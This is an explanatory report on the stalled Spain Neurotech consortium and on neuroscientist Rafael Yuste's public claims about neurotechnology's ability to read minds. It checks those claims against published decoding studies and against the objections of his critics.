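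The director would earn up to €157,000 a year, of which €34,000 depends on performance, and would need an established international reputation. Yuste has one, but the statutes do not mention him or reserve the post for him. They require the consortium to select its staff on merit through open competition. Spanish rules on second jobs apply to the consortium's senior managers, which could make it difficult for a director to keep a laboratory in New York.

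### The position at the end of 2026

The latest official document found on the consortium's activity is a contract for legal services, signed with the state's lawyers on September 2, 2025. The contract, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 23 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), costs €54,600 a year plus tax. Juan Cruz Cigudosa, the secretary of state for science, signed it as president of the Governing Council. By then the consortium had a tax number and could take on obligations, but it was still using the address of the university's engineering school. The address is weak evidence of delay, because the statutes made the school the consortium's initial seat while builders adapted the permanent one.

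The contract also gives the consortium's manager a seat on a joint monitoring committee, but it does not name the manager, so it does not show that anyone held the job. It does not mention a scientific director.

*Spain Neurotech* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the initiative as "active" but describes what the center should achieve "once operational". Spain's representative added the entry in September, and an analyst updated it on December 25, 2025, possibly without rechecking that phrase. Even so, the phrase suggests that the center was not operating a year after the signing.

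A limited search of the web and the news found no later reports of a director, building works, spending or a dispute between the partners, though any of these may exist. The first signs of construction or hiring would more likely appear in public tenders and the university's own notices.

There is also little evidence about Yuste's role at the center. An undated profile by Science Media Centre Spain lists his positions at Columbia and the NeuroRights Foundation, but none at the center. His Bluesky posts from July to mid-November 2025 do not mention the center, although he used the account to publicize a neurotechnology summer course in Madrid and an award he received from the region's health minister, so he was evidently still on good terms with the regional government. The record shows only that he led the design of the scientific program and that the region treated him as the center's future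 director.

Milestone 253 of the recovery plan required the center's AI research projects to be completed in the first quarter of 2026. The partners wrote in their agreement that creating the consortium fulfilled this milestone and milestone 251, which concerned committing at least €500 million to AI research across Spain. Signing the agreement could reasonably count toward milestone 251, but it could not complete research that nobody had started. The partners' own budget also scheduled half of the center's equipment purchases for 2026. It is unclear whether Spain reported milestone 253 as met, or whether the European Commission accepted it.

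The consortium had to give its members audited accounts and a technical report for 2025 by the end of June 2026. These should show whether the €40 million arrived, how much of it the consortium spent, and whether the region handed over the Zenit building. The university agreed to lend the consortium eight offices and a meeting room for its first two years, until December 27, 2026, while the works went on.

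## What has Yuste told the Spanish press, and do his claims hold up?

Yuste has told Spanish audiences for years that technology will soon read and change thoughts, and that laws must be in place before it does. Researchers have decoded words that people only imagined, but those people had electrodes in their brains and were cooperating with the researchers. Yuste has also claimed abilities for headsets that his own examples don't support, and the date by which he predicts everyday use of brain devices is still years away.

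### The argument and its tone

In his Cajal Lecture for the University of Zaragoza, *Las nuevas neurotecnologías y su impacto en la ciencia, medicina y sociedad* (Yuste, 2019), he argued that the mind is the product of operations in the brain. If so, a device that can record and change brain activity should eventually be able to record and change thoughts. He often sums this up as "today in mice, tomorrow in human beings", a phrase the columnist Pato (2025) quoted in *La Voz de Galicia*.

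Yuste made his most detailed predictions in a joint interview with Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, in *El País* around the turn of 2022. *Il futuro della neurotecnologia*, an uncredited Italian translation of Ansede's article, reports that Yuste is certain people will become "hybrids" whose brains connect directly to the internet. Yuste called the convergence of AI and neurotechnology a "perfect storm". He also wanted to reassure readers, and compared the technology to fire and the wheel.

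A year later he sounded more urgent. On February 25, 2023, he called mental privacy "una urgencia" (an urgent matter) in a dialogue with José Manuel Sánchez Ron, a physicist and historian of science, at Madrid's Círculo de Bellas Artes, which printed it in its magazine, *Minerva* (2023). In December 2024 he compared the market for brain data to the Wild West when he spoke to the Senado. In *Nos hallamos al comienzo de una revolución darwiniana de la neurociencia* (Colado, 2025), an interview for the magazine *Telos*, he said that companies selling portable devices "no están reguladas en absoluto" (are not regulated at all). That is wrong for Europe, where data-protection law applies to them. He still calls himself an optimist, but he now says that several dangers he used to place in the future are already here.

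Yuste argues for early rules by citing the Collingridge dilemma, which he described in *El País*. The dilemma is that a new technology is easy to regulate before anyone knows what it will do, but hard to regulate by the time everyone knows. He thinks neurotechnology avoids this problem because animal experiments already show what is coming, though not when.

Yuste also says that about ten years ago, after his laboratory made a mouse respond to an image that wasn't there, he lay awake thinking about the consequences. He calls this his "Oppenheimer moment". He repeated the story in August 2026 in the Argentine newspaper La Prensa (*Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*), and warned that someone could turn people into puppets as his team had done with the mouse. His concern predates that night, though the night may have made him a campaigner. He told CNIC that the 2011 proposal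 to the White House had already stressed the need for regulation, and in April 2013 he acknowledged in the Spanish press that the techniques could be used to read people's thoughts.

### Getting past the filters

In the December 2023 interview, Yuste told CNIC that neurotechnology "bypasses all of the filters that exist in the body". People who read something biased online know it came from outside, even if they believe it. He argued that if a device put the same information straight into their brains, they would take it for their own thought.

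His evidence is his laboratory's laser experiment with thirsty mice. He said the mice behaved the same way whether the information came from outside or inside, and that they interpreted it as their own. Their licking supports only the claim about how they behaved.

Surgeons have better evidence, because they sometimes stimulate the brains of patients who are awake. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (Desmurget and colleagues, 2009) describes seven such patients. When surgeons stimulated one region, patients wanted to move a limb or speak, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved when they had not. When surgeons stimulated another region, patients' limbs moved, but they denied moving. A device can therefore create an urge that feels like a person's own. Creating a political opinion would be far harder, because nobody knows which neurons to stimulate.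 The surgeons had also opened the skull, and a headset that only records activity does not stimulate the brain.

### What headsets can read

Yuste's account of headsets changed within about a year. In the *El País* interview, he said a cap could tell whether its wearer was awake, asleep or paying attention, and that typing by thought might be possible in ten years. Later, at the Círculo, he said a Facebook team had just used a type of helmet sold on Amazon to decode the wearer's speech.

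The closest match is *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez et al., 2023), a study from Facebook's parent company, Meta. The 175 volunteers listened to recorded speech; they did not speak or compose sentences in their heads. A program tried to identify which three-second clip they were hearing, out of more than 1,000. In the best set of brain recordings, it was right 41% of the time on average. Those recordings came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and needs a large scanner in a shielded room. Accuracy was much lower with electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical method that consumer headsets use.

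In December 2024 Yuste told the senators that a group in Sydney had used an EEG cap to decode 40 to 50% of the words that 19 volunteers were thinking. This appears to be DeWave, a system from the University of Technology Sydney, whose main test used recordings of people silently reading printed sentences. Its score of about 40% measures how many words in the program's output also appear in the original sentence, so common words such as "the" help raise it. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo et al., 2024) found that programs of this type did about as well on random noise as on brain recordings. Earlier researchers had given the programs the correct preceding words during testing, which made the next word easy to guess.

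By November 2025 Yuste was telling Colado that companies were starting to sell helmets and headbands that can translate the words people form in their minds. He named no product, and one study suggests that EEG was far from being able to do this. For *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy and colleagues (2025) worked with the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in San Sebastián to record the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorized. The program got 32% of the characters wrong with MEG and 67% wrong with EEG. The volunteers were also moving their fingers, which gives a program more information than silent thought does.

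### What implants and scanners can read

The evidence from implants is much stronger. In August 2025, Yuste spoke on the national radio network Cadena SER about a new study in the journal *Cell*, according to his Bluesky feed (Yuste, 2025). In that study, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The participants imagined saying sentences without trying to speak, and a decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got up to 74% of the words right.

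The team also tested whether the decoder could pick up words that participants had not meant to communicate. It detected some of the numbers when participants silently counted colored shapes on a screen, but its output was mostly nonsense when they thought freely in response to an open question. The researchers then made the decoder ignore inner speech until the user imagined a chosen phrase, which it recognized more than 98% of the time.

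The counting result is the best support for Yuste's warning about privacy, because it shows that a device built to help someone speak can pick up words they meant to keep private. The lock is just as relevant to lawmakers, who could require one in every implant of this kind.

Scanners outside the skull can recover the gist of a sentence, if not the exact words. In 2023 Tang and colleagues trained a decoder on three volunteers, each of whom spent 16 hours in an MRI scanner listening to stories. Telos (2023) reported that the press covered the result with headlines about mind-reading machines, although the original paper made clear that much work remained. The volunteers could defeat the decoder by counting or by silently telling themselves a different story. In 2025 two members of the team reduced the training for a new person to about an hour by adapting a decoder built from other people's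 scans. The need for long training is therefore becoming a weaker protection, but the person still has to cooperate and lie still in a large MRI scanner.

Yuste told the Círculo audience that language and thought are so closely related that decoding speech puts researchers on the verge of decoding mental activity. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, point to people who have lost almost all language through brain damage but can still do arithmetic or work out what someone else believes. A perfect decoder of inner speech would miss that kind of thinking.

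His better argument, which he made at the Círculo, is that AI is improving so fast that companies may later be able to decode the recordings they are storing now. Gil had argued in *El País* that even crude sensors could reveal a lot once enough people wear them. Both are good reasons to limit what companies keep. However, no program can recover a signal that the headset never picked up through the skull.

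### The forecasts so far

| When Yuste said it | What he expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2022 | Wearable devices that decode mental activity in about 10 years | Due around 2032 |
| Around the turn of 2022 | Devices that put information into the brain 10 years after that | Due around 2042 |
| December 2024 | A device on everyone's head in "five or ten years" | Due between 2029 and 2034 |
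| December 2024 | UN protection for brain activity in a year or two, if all went well | A non-binding UNESCO recommendation in November 2025, but no treaty |
| December 2024 | The signing of Spain Neurotech's consortium, perhaps the next month | The partners signed 11 days later |

Yuste's political predictions have held up well in Spain but less well at the UN, where he hoped for changes to human rights treaties. It is too early to judge his main technological forecasts. He said in *El País* that people without a head sensor would be left behind in ten years, as people without a smartphone are now, and his later estimate to the senators covers roughly the same period.

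Other people's timelines have not shortened. In October 2026, *Cerebros conectados* (2026), in the Panamanian newspaper La Prensa, still predicted that brains would be connected to phones and other everyday technology in about a decade. *La ciencia* (2026), in Puerto Rico's El Nuevo Día, covered the same prospect and quoted the neuroscientist Rajesh Rao on his hopes for AI modeled on the brain.

### Spanish doubts, and his replies

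Sánchez Ron shared Yuste's optimism about privacy but doubted that governments could guarantee fair access to enhancement. He expected companies and specialized clinics to sell it to those who could pay. He also thought it premature to discuss improving the brain when nobody understands it. Herran (2024) makes a similar point in *Neurotecnología y privacidad mental*, where she writes that the BRAIN Initiative's promoters admit it has not met expectations.

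Sánchez Ron then asked how many scientists shared Yuste's concern about neurorights. Yuste replied that there was no such concern ("No existe"). This was an exaggeration, and unfair to his own allies. According to an article in *Telos*, more than 150 neuroscientists, ethicists, lawyers and others met in San Francisco in 2002 to discuss the ethics of the field, 15 years before his Columbia workshop. The article also gives the same warning as Bublitz, that strict rules could obstruct research.

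Pablo de Lora, a philosopher of law at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, doubts that neural data deserve the attention they get. In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos* (2026), he asks whether neural data can be traced to an individual as DNA can. To some extent they can. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting* (2015), Finn and colleagues used earlier MRI scans of 126 people to match new scans to the right person more than 90% of the time. A cheap headband records far less than an MRI scanner, but the company that sells it usually has the customer's name anyway.

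In the Senate, Mario Zubiaga asked why anyone would need to enter the brain when Instagram can already predict from people's behavior what they want. Yuste agreed that social media companies know too much, but said brain data would be far worse because it could reveal things people don't know about themselves. That may become true, but for now a company can probably learn more from someone's searches and purchases than from an EEG headband.

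Yuste's boldest remarks at that hearing were about the benefits. He suggested that doctors might one day treat the brains of people who start wars, and that countries might scan future leaders and reject those with an overactive amygdala, a region involved in aggression. He admitted that he was naive about politics. The science is also weak, because the amygdala responds to fear and many other things, and no scan can reliably predict who would start a war. The proposal also seems inconsistent with his view that brain activity should be "sacrosanct", since candidates who had to be scanned to hold office could hardly refuse.

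When Colado put to him the view that existing law is enough, Yuste called it mistaken and based on ignorance. He said it was unprofessional to claim that laws are perfect and never need to change, but legal critics such as Bublitz don't claim that. He has firmer support from regulators. ElHuffPost's *Los expertos en privacidad coinciden* (2026) reported in June that data-protection authorities from Spain, Portugal and Latin America expect "brain spying" to become possible in the not very distant future and want limits on the technology. Their agreement shows that his concern has spread well beyond his foundation, though data regulators are not experts on how soon a headset will be able to do this. Velasco Caballero argues that any regulation should start from both the state of the science and an ethical judgment about it.

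### What he wants from Spain

In *El País*, Yuste said he would advise both Pedro Sánchez and Joe Biden to appoint a scientist as vice president. He has since made more specific requests, for a law on neural data and for a national center that he described to the senators as a Spanish version of the BRAIN Initiative. He often mentions Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish founder of modern neuroscience, but mostly to explain how hard the brain is to understand. His case for Spain is largely economic. He thinks the country's better climate and lower cost of living could attract researchers from northern Europe, as California attracted Americans.

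He also wants Spain to lead on regulation, and told the senators that the country should be known for protecting brain activity as well as for playing good football. By November 2025 he hoped Cantabria's digital health bill would help achieve this. He told Colado that the bill could set off a domino effect across Europe like the one he saw in the United States, where about ten states were considering laws on neural data.
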